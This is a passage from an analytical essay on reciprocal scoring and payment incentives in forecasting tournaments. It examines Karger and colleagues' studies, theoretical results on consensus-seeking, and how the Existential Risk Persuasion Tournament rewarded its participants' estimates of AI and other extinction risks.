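Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they could reasonably regard as much better than themselves, rather than each other. He considers this closer to a proxy scoring rule, which is a proper scoring rule applied to a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average of other forecasts. If people trust the stand-in more than their own judgment, they have a strong reason to aim for the truth. That reason is weaker when two equally skilled groups predict each other, as Karger and colleagues intend. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters might respond differently and be better at colluding.

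The participants don't seem to have thought much about the superforecasters. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was, even though only the reciprocal group had a prize for matching it. For example, the superforecasters expected about 75,000 new COVID-19 cases in India on June 30, while the Brier group said about 118,000 and the reciprocal group about 122,000. Most people probably just answered the question, as the organisers wanted, but this means the study can't show what happens when people are good at predicting each other and use that skill to win.

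After explaining the scoring, Karger and colleagues encouraged the reciprocal group not to think strategically, telling them that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Lehmann's review covers several experiments in which researchers told people that honesty would maximise their reward without explaining why. He calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably improves answers. Some of the reciprocal group's gain over the unscored group may come from that reassurance, and some may come from a second reward, since the researchers told both scored groups that the winners could enter future competitions as superforecasters.

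Awarding prizes to the top five is not a proper scoring rule, even when a proper score determines the ranking. With more than 400 competitors, a cautious forecaster will probably finish in the middle and win nothing. An unusual forecast, which may score very well or very badly, offers a better chance of a prize. Sempere and Lawsen show how much altering a proper rule can change the incentives. On platforms that multiply a Brier score by the forecaster's participation rate, someone who believes that an event has a 1% chance can sometimes do best by entering 100%. The top-five prizes applied to both scored groups in Study 1, so they don't bias the comparison between them in an obvious way, but neither group had a strict incentive to be honest. The prize money was also small, averaging less than $1.20 a person if each group had its own five prizes.

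The ten questions also resolved within four weeks, and the researchers gave participants a link to historical data for each. Two careful people who look up the same temperature records will reach similar answers, and each can expect the other to. Superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions like these. Extinction questions have no such records, and short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so the other group's known accuracy is a much weaker reason to expect its median to be right.

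Study 1 didn't involve tiny probabilities either, but Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) tested low-probability events and found that proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring.

### Study 2: ranking COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many American lives various pandemic policies would save, a question that nobody can fully check. They recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting. Each person forecast total US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then forecast the 2020 total again for each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies, as if the government had imposed it immediately. The difference between the two 2020 forecasts estimates the policy's effect. Assuming immediate action keeps that estimate from being distorted by governments' tendency to impose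 mandates when deaths are already high.

The tournament lasted two weeks. For the first four days, participants worked alone and could not use message boards or see their team's forecasts. The payment rule followed the theory more closely than in Study 1. Each person's prize fell linearly with the average squared difference between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between their median estimates of lives saved in 2020 was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was lower for their pessimistic estimates (0.60 at the 25th percentile) and optimistic ones (0.74 at the 75th). For 2021, when they judged only five of the thirteen options, it was 0.85. The forecasters thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, preventing about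 48,000 deaths in 2020. Their separate estimates for the three measures added up to 65,000, so they expected the effects to overlap.

The only forecasts in Study 2 that could be checked against outcomes were those of deaths with no change in policy, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000, and the reported toll was just under 379,000, between the forecasters' 75th and 95th percentiles. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, but the country had already reported nearly 317,000 deaths by late September, above the 95th percentile of 300,000.

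Karger and colleagues compared the policy ranking with later research, which defined the policies somewhat differently.

| Policy | Median estimate of deaths prevented in 2020 | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | Weak evidence of benefit relative to other measures |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | Strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities |
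| Closing schools | 15,000 | Probably did less than strict mask rules |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the weakest evidence of benefit |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | Limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures |

The clearest mismatch is the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than those most American states adopted. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander compared the ranking with a study by Brauner and colleagues and found the same mismatch. He thought Brauner and colleagues had measured what a stay-at-home order adds to more specific restrictions, while the forecasters had counted those restrictions as part of the order. He found the rest of the ranking roughly right.

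Alexander also said that a closer match wouldn't have impressed him much, because the forecasters could have found the Brauner study and repeated its results, as he had. The same objection applies to the agreement between the teams, which had no contact but could read the same research. Two groups that rely on the same study will agree whether or not it is right. Karger and colleagues accept in their 2022 proposal that teams may converge because they share a misconception.

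After the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked participants anonymously whether they had reported what they believed. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference from their true beliefs at about 15%. Participants could give more than one reason. The most common, given by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was wrong. Five thought they could see patterns in how people would answer, four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

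## Does predicting other people's forecasts pull answers toward consensus?

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict other people's forecasts, so someone who disagrees with those people can earn more by hiding the disagreement. Critics compare this to a beauty contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. Newspaper readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. Readers who want to win pick the faces they think others will pick. Because the others are doing the same, a shrewd reader tries to guess what everybody expects everybody else to choose.

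Sempere says in *Better scoring rules* that reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to predict what will be the mainstream opinion among forecasters rather than reality, and he proposes two rules to replace it. Karger and colleagues themselves list the beauty contest among the forerunners of their method. Their defence depends on choosing the other entrants well, so that looking for the truth is the best way to guess those entrants' answers.

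### What organisers can learn by paying for agreement

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, studied the simplest version of this payment, output agreement, in which two people answer the same question separately and both earn more the closer their answers are. In the ESP game, for example, two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

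In Waggoner and Chen's model, the world is in one of several possible states, and each player can tell some of the states apart but not others. Both players start with the same probabilities for the states. A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Waggoner and Chen prove that if both players give the best answer based only on common knowledge, either would lose money by switching to another answer. If both answer honestly instead, often at least one of them could switch without losing money.

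Suppose two players answer a question that has two possible answers, "low" and "high". If each earns a point when their answers match and nothing when they don't, they can stop answering honestly.

| State | Probability | Right answer | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Low | It is state 1 | It is state 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 35% | High | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 1 or 2 |
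| 3 | 25% | High | It is state 2 or 3 | It is state 3 |

Suppose player 1 starts out honest, saying "low" in state 1 and "high" otherwise. Player 2 can't tell state 1 from state 2, and state 1 is slightly more likely (53%), so player 2 says "low" in both and "high" only in state 3. Player 1 can't tell state 2 from state 3, and there is a 58% chance that it is state 2 and player 2 will say "low", so player 1 switches to "low" in both. Player 1 now says "low" in every state, and player 2 does best to do the same. Both then always say "low", although "high" is right 60% of the time and both players know it is right in state 3.

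Waggoner and Chen have a more encouraging result for reciprocal scoring, which asks for a number and penalises the squared distance. When players report an average under a squared penalty, the same back-and-forth reasoning always settles on the average that common knowledge implies. But this doesn't help a forecaster who has private evidence. If the two players in the example had to state the probability that the answer is "high", they would settle on 60% in every state, including state 3, where both know the answer is "high".

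Waggoner and Chen also prove that when organisers can't check the answers, no payment scheme can be guaranteed to elicit more than common knowledge unless the organisers assume something about what the players know. In their proof, one player is much better informed than the rest. The others' answers don't vary with what she knows, so the same report pays her best in every state. The beauty-contest objection therefore applies to peer prediction in general, and the case for each scheme depends on how believable its assumptions are.

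Real forecasters may do better than the theorem suggests. Lehmann notes that a group's median can be more accurate than its members, so people have more reason to use private information when they predict a median than when they predict one person. He also mentions the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that most others share one's opinion. Someone with this bias who tries to guess the majority view will report their own.

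### Forecasters who expect disagreement

In the model by Karger and colleagues, a forecaster does best to report a weighted average, which equals their own belief only if they expect the others to centre on it too. A forecaster who knows that the other group disagrees can't expect this.

If the prize for matching (π) matters three times as much to a forecaster as the truth (α), the report is one quarter the forecaster's own belief and three quarters their guess of the other group's median. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 0.5% should report about 1.6%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.3% but expects a median of 3% should report about 2.3%.

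| Prize relative to truth (π/α) | Believes 5%, expects 0.5% | Believes 0.3%, expects 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2.75% | 1.65% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 0.95% | 2.7% |

The payment pulls each report toward the estimates of the group the forecaster is predicting, so it lowers an extinction estimate only when the group's estimates are lower than the forecaster's own. The upward pull is proportionally stronger. With π three times α, the first forecaster reports about a third of their belief, while the second reports nearly eight times theirs. This happens because the formula averages probabilities, and the average of a tiny number and a larger one is close in size to the larger one.

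If two teams predict each other, each also has to allow for the other's shading. Suppose everyone on one team believes 5%, everyone on the other believes 0.5%, and both teams know this. With the same weights, the reports settle at about 3.1% and 2.4%, where each team is giving its best reply to the other. The reports and the beliefs both average 2.75%, but the gap between the reports is only a seventh of the gap between the beliefs. A policy-maker who saw only the reports would think the teams nearly agreed.

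Organisers can avoid part of this by assigning forecasters to teams at random, so that both teams contain the same mix of views. For example, each team might have five members, who believe 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 3% and 10%. If they all correctly expect the other team's median to be 0.5%, they would report 0.4%, 0.45%, 0.5%, 1.1% and 2.9%. The median stays at 0.5%, because everyone moves toward it and nobody crosses it. The mean falls from 2.8% to 1.1%, and the most worried member now appears only moderately worried.

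The median is unaffected only if people guess it correctly. If all five expected the other team to say 0.1%, perhaps because they thought higher numbers would sound foolish, the median report would fall to 0.2%. The other team could make the same mistake, and neither would learn that its members privately held higher estimates.

Nobody has measured π or α, so it is unclear how strongly real forecasters would feel this pull. If the penalty is $100 times the squared distance, someone who believes 5% and reports it loses about 20 cents when the other median is 0.5%. Most people who care at all about stating their real view would accept that loss. A prize for top-ranked forecasters would give them a stronger reason to shade their answers.

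### Do the safeguards work for AI extinction?

Karger and colleagues anticipate reasons why forecasters might depart from their beliefs, and they reply to each. The first is that a forecaster may suspect the other team is biased, for example too optimistic about pandemics. They answer that betting on bias doesn't work when the other team has a strong track record. Superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated in earlier tournaments, on subjects from elections to economic output, and even when predicting events in simulated societies.

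This is a good reply when the question is next month's oil price. But on AI extinction, the other team has no track record and never will. The nearest substitute is accuracy on short-run questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on those. So there are no scores that would change the mind of an AI expert who thinks superforecasters underestimate AI, or of a superforecaster who thinks the experts are alarmists.

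Even a good track record would reduce the incentive only if it persuaded forecasters to change their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster agrees that the other team is usually right but thinks it is wrong about AI. That forecaster still expects the team's median to differ from their own belief, and so earns more by moving their answer toward it.

Karger and colleagues come close to conceding this. They write in their 2022 proposal that "the unknowability of priors is critical", meaning that forecasters mustn't be able to guess what the other team thought before it studied the question. In 2021 they contrasted their method with a proposal by Scoblic and colleagues, who wanted forecasters to predict the forecasts of four schools of thought on China. Everyone knows roughly where each school stands, so that exercise tests how well a forecaster can turn a school's arguments into probabilities. Karger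 and colleagues thought superforecasters were different because outsiders couldn't easily infer their leanings.

The XPT's median forecasts of AI extinction are public, at 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Anyone in a later tournament who has to predict the forecasts of a superforecaster panel therefore has an obvious place to start. They would be predicting the views of a school of thought, however the organisers describe the task.

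The second worry is that forecasters will ignore private information. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language. If the other team is unlikely to have seen it, the forecaster does best to ignore it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most information of this kind. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

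The result depends heavily on the 10%. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the article about 60% of the time. Suppose the article convinces everyone who reads it that the risk is 5%, while a team that hasn't seen it will say 0.5%. A forecaster who has read it should then expect the other median to be about 2.3%. If π is three times α, the forecaster should report about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the 50 chances are independent. If all the members read the same websites and speak the same languages, adding members helps much less.

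One person who finds the article can't move the median of a team of 50 alone. They have to share it and convince about half the team. In most tournaments this sharing is doubtful because, as Sempere and Lawsen point out, rewards for doing better than other forecasters discourage people from sharing what they know. They suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, have blank comments. Reciprocal scoring is better in this respect if each person's pay depends only on how far their forecast is from the other team's, because helping a teammate then doesn't lower their own pay.

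Convincing people is the harder part for AI extinction. Some relevant facts are private, such as what a company's staff know about an unreleased model. But much of the disagreement is about how to weigh arguments that both sides have read. XPT participants debated for months, and neither group persuaded the other much. A forecaster can be nearly certain that the other team has seen an argument and still expect that team not to change its mind. The reply about large teams therefore works only for facts that people accept once they see them.

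The last worry is collusion, and the reply to it is the most convincing. Besides anonymous membership and extra teams, Karger and colleagues suggest monitoring how forecasters reason and scoring each person against randomly chosen members of other teams. None of these measures depends on the subject, so they should work as well for forecasts of extinction from AI as for oil prices.

But forecasters can coordinate without contact if they all know the same public number. Waggoner and Chen prove that schemes of this kind nearly always have an equilibrium where players' answers reveal nothing about what they know. For extinction, people could settle on a number from a well-known survey or the community forecast on Metaculus. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because nobody has to know who else is copying.

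### Copying the crowd on ordinary platforms

Forecasting sites that score people against real outcomes also reward some copying. Sempere and Lawsen show that when a site scores people by how much they beat the other forecasters' average Brier score, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by entering the community average than by leaving it blank. Suppose two people forecast 10% and 30%, and a third copies their average of 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the copier's Brier score is 0.04, while the other two average 0.05. If it does happen, the scores are 0.64 and 0.65. The copier beats the average by 0.01 either way.

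One of the two, who ranked among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus at the time, estimated that someone who thoughtlessly copied the community median there could reach the top 100 within a few months. They think such copying makes the community forecast slow to respond to news, because copiers rarely return to update. They are less worried about people who start from the community median and adjust it a little, since those adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast.

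On those sites, someone who knows better than the crowd can beat it, because the question eventually resolves. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who is right about extinction when the other team is wrong loses money and never recovers it, because the forecast is never scored against the outcome.

### Asking for the belief and the guess separately

The pull toward consensus matters only if it affects the published estimates. It does when organisers ask a single question, such as "What is the probability of extinction?", and pay people for matching another group's answer, because the payment then distorts the same answer that gets published. Both of Karger and colleagues' studies worked this way, so any pull fed directly into their results, including the ranking of COVID-19 policies.

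Organisers can instead ask forecasters for their own belief and their guess about the other group as two questions, and pay only for the guess. Karger and colleagues' plan to "shadow" long-run questions would do this for extinction. Someone who believes 5% and expects the others to say 0.5% can report both numbers, and the prize gives them no reason to change the 5%.

The second question should ask forecasters to predict the other group's stated beliefs, not its guesses. Members of that group then have no financial reason to shade those beliefs, so the regress in Keynes's contest ends after one step. If the organisers score guesses against other guesses, the regress starts again, but it does less harm because it doesn't affect the published beliefs.

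A drawback is that forecasters aren't paid for the first answer, their own estimate. Organisers have to hope that predicting others' forecasts also improves forecasters' own estimates, and that they don't simply give the same answer twice. Karger and colleagues expect participants to wonder why they are answering seemingly the same question twice, and plan to explain the reasons. Organisers also shouldn't promise to score the stated belief at the deadline, because forecasters would again be paid for it only if they survived.

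### Has anyone measured the pull?

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how far paying people for agreement moves them from their own beliefs toward a consensus. Such an experiment would have to record people's beliefs before telling them how they will be paid, then pay some of them to match a group they know disagrees with them, using questions whose answers can be checked.

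Lehmann's 2025 review calls the evidence on whether these schemes make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". The studies it covers mostly measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether people reported their own views. People who replace their own view with that of a well-informed crowd will often become more accurate, so scores could improve even if the schemes pull answers strongly toward consensus.

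One older experiment suggests that paying people to predict each other's answers may make them less accurate. Lehmann describes a 2018 study by Court and colleagues, who asked people to predict the box-office revenue of films in Australia and paid them more for coming closer to the median answer. The participants did better than random guessing, but they were much more accurate on other questions where they earned money for matching the true outcomes. However, the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, and Lehmann says it isn't clear how well the participants understood that they were predicting each other.

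Karger and colleagues' studies show little sign of a strong pull, but neither tested for it where it should be strongest. In Study 1, the people offered a prize for matching superforecasters could not see the superforecasters' answers and had no particular reason to think those answers differed from their own. In Study 2, the forecasters who admitted to misreporting said their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15%. Someone who believes 5% and shades by that much would report about 4.3%, far from the 1.6% in the example above. But the two teams in Study 2 largely agreed, so they had little to shade toward, whereas the two XPT groups' medians on AI extinction differ by a factor of eight.

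## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament pay people for?

Participants in the XPT stated their own probability for each risk and separately predicted what other participants would say. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded the predictions about other participants. The published medians, including the 0.38% and 3% for AI extinction by 2100, summarise participants' own probabilities.

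The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It mentions no reward for participants' own estimates for 2100, and the organisers would have had nothing to score those estimates against. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports both what strong believers in AI risk forecast and how far they misjudged other people's forecasts, so each person must have given their own forecast and a prediction of other people's.

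### Who took part

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his research team recruited participants in spring 2022. In their call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they looked for people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and could spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. Participants would work alone and then in teams. Hadshar describes four stages, which the organisers designed to reward accurate predictions and rationales that helped others predict more accurately.

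Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but the superforecasters' median for AI extinction comes from 88 people. She probably swapped the two figures, and there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

A reader of the full report, commenting on the institute's announcement, noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If there were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters stayed to the end, so nearly two thirds of those who stayed were superforecasters.

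Some of the labels may also be wrong. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one person who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster said he or she had been accepted and had taken part for a while. Another believed the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster, although he wasn't one. These accounts are unverified, and a few mislabelled people would barely move the median of a group of 88.

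### What the organisers offered

In the call, the organisers promised each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, "depending on your level of engagement and accuracy". At three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, the minimum is $42 to $56 an hour and the maximum is $208 to $278. They didn't specify how much of the payment depended on engagement and how much on accuracy.

The organizers also offered prizes for filling in the application form. Ten applicants would win $2,000 each, and more accurate answers to certain forecasting questions would raise an applicant's chance of winning. Paying more money for a better score guarantees honesty only from people who are indifferent to risk, even when the scoring rule is proper. Here the prize is always $2,000, so cautious people and risk-takers both want the highest possible chance of winning it. If that chance rises in line with a proper score, both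 do best by answering honestly.

The rewards in the tournament itself affected each kind of answer differently.

| What participants submitted | What organisers could compare it with | Effect on an extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast for 2024 or 2030 | The outcome | Only survivors can collect, so zero pays best |
| Own forecast for 2050 or 2100 | Nothing in time to pay anyone | No financial reason to shade it or to work hard on it |
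| Prediction of others' forecasts for 2050 or 2100 | The others' forecasts | Rewards knowing what others think, without touching the participant's own estimate |
| Written rationale | Its effect on other people's forecasts | Rewards arguments that readers accept |

The survivors-only problem therefore applies to AI extinction by 2030 but not by 2100. Someone who entered zero for 2030 to protect their score could still give any probability for 2100 without contradicting themselves.

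### The reward for a good guess about extinction

Even the predictions of other people's forecasts can't have been worth much on the extinction questions, unless the organisers gave those questions special weight. Suppose the whole $8,000 between the lowest and highest payment depended on accuracy, and the organisers divided it equally among the tournament's 172 questions, at about $47 each. Suppose they also scored predictions by squared distance, as Karger and colleagues did in their earlier studies. A participant who predicted that superforecasters would say 3%, when their median was 0.38%, would then lose about 3 cents. Being ten percentage points off on any other question would cost 47 cents.

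A participant who wanted money would have worked on the questions where opinions varied by tens of percentage points. This makes it less likely that money either distorted or improved the extinction forecasts.

Prizes for the best-ranked participants would have made small differences in score matter more. On the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers told applicants that they would "compete" on accuracy and on the persuasiveness of their rationales. A score difference worth 3 cents could decide a close ranking, but it would rarely do so in a contest with 172 questions, because ordinary errors on the other questions would be much larger.

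A participant could also have tried to earn more by changing the answer they had to predict. Someone who predicted that superforecasters would say 3% could try to persuade them to raise their forecasts to 3%. But with 88 answers, persuading one person moves the median at most to a neighbouring answer. Many people round their forecasts to the same few numbers, so the median would often not move.

### Rewards for persuasion

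The organisers wanted participants to change each other's minds "in the right direction". For a question about 2024, they could check the direction afterwards. If a rationale persuaded a reader to move from 40% to 20% and the event didn't happen, it had made the reader's forecast more accurate. For extinction by 2100 there is no outcome to check, so a reward for persuasion has to depend on something else, such as how many readers moved or whether they moved toward the other group's median.

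Rewarding any movement in readers' forecasts favours arguments that readers already find plausible. A participant who believed the risk was 20% might have had more success arguing for 2%, which readers at 0.4% would find easier to accept. This would distort the participant's rationale rather than their forecast, though someone who has argued for 2% in front of their team may feel awkward about entering 20%.

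Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts, with their knowledge, and superforecasters, with their skill at prediction, would come to agree on good estimates. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

One reason may be that the tournament paid people for persuading others. A superforecaster who read a good argument about AI and raised their estimate for 2100 from 0.4% to 2% earned nothing for the effort. On a question about 2024, the same effort could improve their score. If this difference mattered, people should have revised their short-range forecasts more readily than their long-range ones, at least on questions where they initially disagreed by the same amount.

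Participants who discussed the tournament afterwards mostly blamed its format. One said the subject was too complex for comment threads in which people replied at different times, and had wanted to set up calls to work out why people disagreed. Another usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant was on a team of about a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames, and thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging. Anonymity is one of the safeguards against collusion that Karger and colleagues recommend for reciprocal scoring, but it may have made persuasion harder here.

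### Percentages or odds

Participants entered probabilities as percentages, and this may have affected their answers more than the money did. When the institute surveyed the general public, people gave far lower estimates of extinction risk if asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. A reader of the report put the difference at a factor of a million.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this had surprised the team but probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader accepted that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that if switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, the published numbers would still be misleading. Another reader suspected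 that the survey's examples of very unlikely events, rather than the odds themselves, had lowered the answers.

Paying people to predict each other can't correct an error caused by the answer format, because the reward depends on what the others answer, errors included. Suppose everybody would say 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10,000 when asked for odds. If the tournament asks for percentages, a participant who noticed this would still earn most by predicting that the others will say 1%.

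### Why did better guessers give lower estimates?

The institute found that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. If that skill is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to trust the lower probabilities.

The argument for trusting people who predict other forecasters well is the same one behind reciprocal scoring. They have probably read the others' arguments, understood which ones were strong, and kept their own opinions from getting in the way, and these habits also help with forecasting the world. But the Forecasting Research Institute says it is still testing intersubjective accuracy as an early indicator of reliable long-range forecasts.

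The false-consensus effect could also produce this pattern without any difference in skill. Most participants gave low estimates, so those with low estimates who assumed that others shared their views would guess others' estimates well.

Suppose the five forecasters who believe the risk is 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 3% and 10% each guess a median halfway between the true median and their own belief.

| Own belief | Guess of the median | Error in percentage points | Guess relative to the true median |
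|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 0.6 times |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0.8 times |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 1 time |
| 3% | 1.75% | 1.25 | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 5.25% | 4.75 | 10.5 times |

All five forecasters are equally prone to project their views onto others, but the two most worried look by far the worst at predicting what others think. This is because probabilities can't go below zero, which limits how wrong a low guess can be. The superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 0.01%. A guess of 0% would have been off by 0.01 percentage points, and a guess of 1% would have been off by 99 times as much.

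Asking about each group separately reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose participants attribute their own estimate of AI extinction to both groups. Someone who believes 0.38% is exactly right about the superforecasters and 2.62 points too low for the AI experts. Anyone whose estimate is from 0.38% to the experts' 3% has the same total error. Someone who believes 0% is off by a total of 3.38 points, and someone who believes 10% is off by 16.62.

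The pattern holds for every source of risk, but this is weaker support than it appears. The institute also found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. If the same people give low estimates for every risk, and low estimates make it easy to guess the others' answers, one cause would produce the pattern for all the risks.

Two comparisons could separate skill from projection. The first is to measure the correlation separately among superforecasters and among experts, since the overall correlation could arise just because superforecasters give lower estimates on average and have more practice at tournaments. The second is to use questions on which most participants gave a high probability. If good guessers are skilled, they should do well on these questions too, but if their own estimates are merely typical, people with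 high estimates should do better.

Participants' accuracy on the questions that have since resolved was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, which slightly favours projection. If predicting others well reflected a general skill at judging evidence, and that skill led people to low estimates, the most accurate forecasters should have given low estimates. But 38 questions may be too few to detect a modest relationship.

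The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the institute's working paper in 2024. It later used the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the version published in a journal in 2025. According to Claude's comparison, the journal version hadn't adopted several major suggestions, including a request for further statistical metrics and inference. An AI model's comparison needs checking, but the correlation between guessing well and giving low estimates is the kind of result that would benefit from further statistical analysis.

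### Worried forecasters overestimated other people's worry

Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors found that strong AI-risk proponents overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk, as we would expect if they were projecting their own views onto others. This error counted against them for the bonuses, so it was probably sincere.

Their social surroundings could have produced the same mistake. According to the institute's report, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. That is roughly 42 of the 169 participants. People who mostly discuss AI with others who are worried about it could easily misjudge what the other three quarters of the participants think, even if they don't assume that others share their opinions. They may also have expected their arguments to persuade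 more people than they did.

Participants also feel less pull toward the consensus if they think it is closer to their own view than it is. Suppose the organisers had paid for a single answer, and a participant believed 10% while the other group's median was 0.38%. With the prize mattering three times as much as the truth, the participant would report about 2.8% if they guessed the median correctly, but about 6.3% if they thought it was 5%. So even under the payment scheme most likely to produce conformity, the most worried participants would have conformed less than the theory suggests, because they overestimated how worried others were.

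None of this shows that their estimates of AI risk were wrong, since a minority that is right about a danger may still misjudge how many people agree with it. Karger and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that participants may have looked for evidence confirming their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. That explanation concerns reputation more than money.

### How participants treated the money

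In the public discussion of the results, participants described the money as a reason to keep going. One who found the tournament a drag at times was motivated by having made a commitment, wanting more forecasting in the world, and being paid "for good performance and for just keeping at it". Nobody in that discussion described changing a long-range forecast to earn more, but people may be reluctant to admit this in public. The forecasters who admitted to misreporting in the COVID-19 study did so anonymously.

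Another participant lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. One initial forecast on a pandemic question took about 90 minutes. At that pace, the 36 to 48 hours in the call would cover 24 to 32 forecasts. All 172 questions would take 258 hours, and even the top payment of $10,000 would come to only $39 an hour. The real total was surely lower, since many questions asked about the same risk at different dates. But a participant who was short of time had good reason to answer some questions quickly, and the unpaid estimate for 2100 was an obvious one to rush.

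The time required may also have affected which experts took part. A reader argued that superforecasters see spending long hours on tournaments as part of who they are, while for an expert doing so is strange. The experts who signed up might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. He proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. If he is right, the offer of $2,000 to $10,000 affected the experts' median mainly by determining who was willing to answer.

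One participant thought attrition contributed to the failure to converge but that other causes mattered more. This person believed that experts were biased toward rating the risks too high and superforecasters toward rating them too low, and that strong team identities may have encouraged "tribal stubbornness" on both sides.

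## What does reputation reward when no feedback will come?

A good answer on an extinction question was worth at most a few cents in the XPT, but forecasters also care about their reputations. Superforecasters earned their title through a public record, and researchers need colleagues, funders and journalists to take them seriously. Reputational rewards follow no fixed formula, and readers can admire or mock a forecast now, decades before anyone knows whether it was good.

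### Survival looks like a failed prediction

Each year that humanity survives, readers can mock anyone who gave extinction a high probability. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to say that the forecaster was right. A high forecast can therefore damage a reputation but never repair it, much as a payment made only if humanity survives can reward only low forecasts.

Survival to 2100 should count only slightly against a forecast of 3% extinction risk, because it is only 1.027 times as likely under a forecast of 0.38%. A reader who thought in 2022 that the two forecasts were equally likely to be right should think in 2101 that the lower one has a 50.7% chance of being right. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, each year without extinction favours the lower forecast by a factor of about 1.0003. About 112 separate Earths would have to survive to 2100 before the evidence favoured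 the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

| Forecast compared with 0.38% | Factor by which survival favours 0.38% | Chance that 0.38% is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 50.7% |
| 10% | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 57.0% |
| 50% | 1.99 | 66.6% |
| 90% | 9.96 | 90.9% |

Humanity's survival is strong evidence only against people who were nearly certain of extinction. They deserve to lose some standing, and they will lose it sooner if they predicted an early date.

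Most readers won't do this division. People tend to judge a forecast by what happened, and many will remember only whether the forecaster "said it would happen". Someone who gave a 3% chance and someone who gave 0.38% both thought extinction very unlikely, so these readers have no reason to prefer either. The risk is to whoever becomes known for warning about extinction, whatever probability they gave. A researcher who spends ten years publicising a 3% risk may be remembered as having predicted the end of the world. This gives the researcher a reason to talk less about the estimate, but only a weak reason to lower it to 0.38%.

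*False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, discusses the trade-off between missing real threats and raising false alarms. It replies to Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because short-run tournaments can't measure extreme risks. In its illustration, superforecasters who want to catch half of the events that will happen must accept false alarms on 16% of those that won't, and to catch 99% they must accept false alarms on 90%. For ordinary forecasters the rates are 31% and 96%. Better forecasters face a better trade-off, but someone still has to choose how many false alarms to accept, and the paper leaves that choice to policy-makers.

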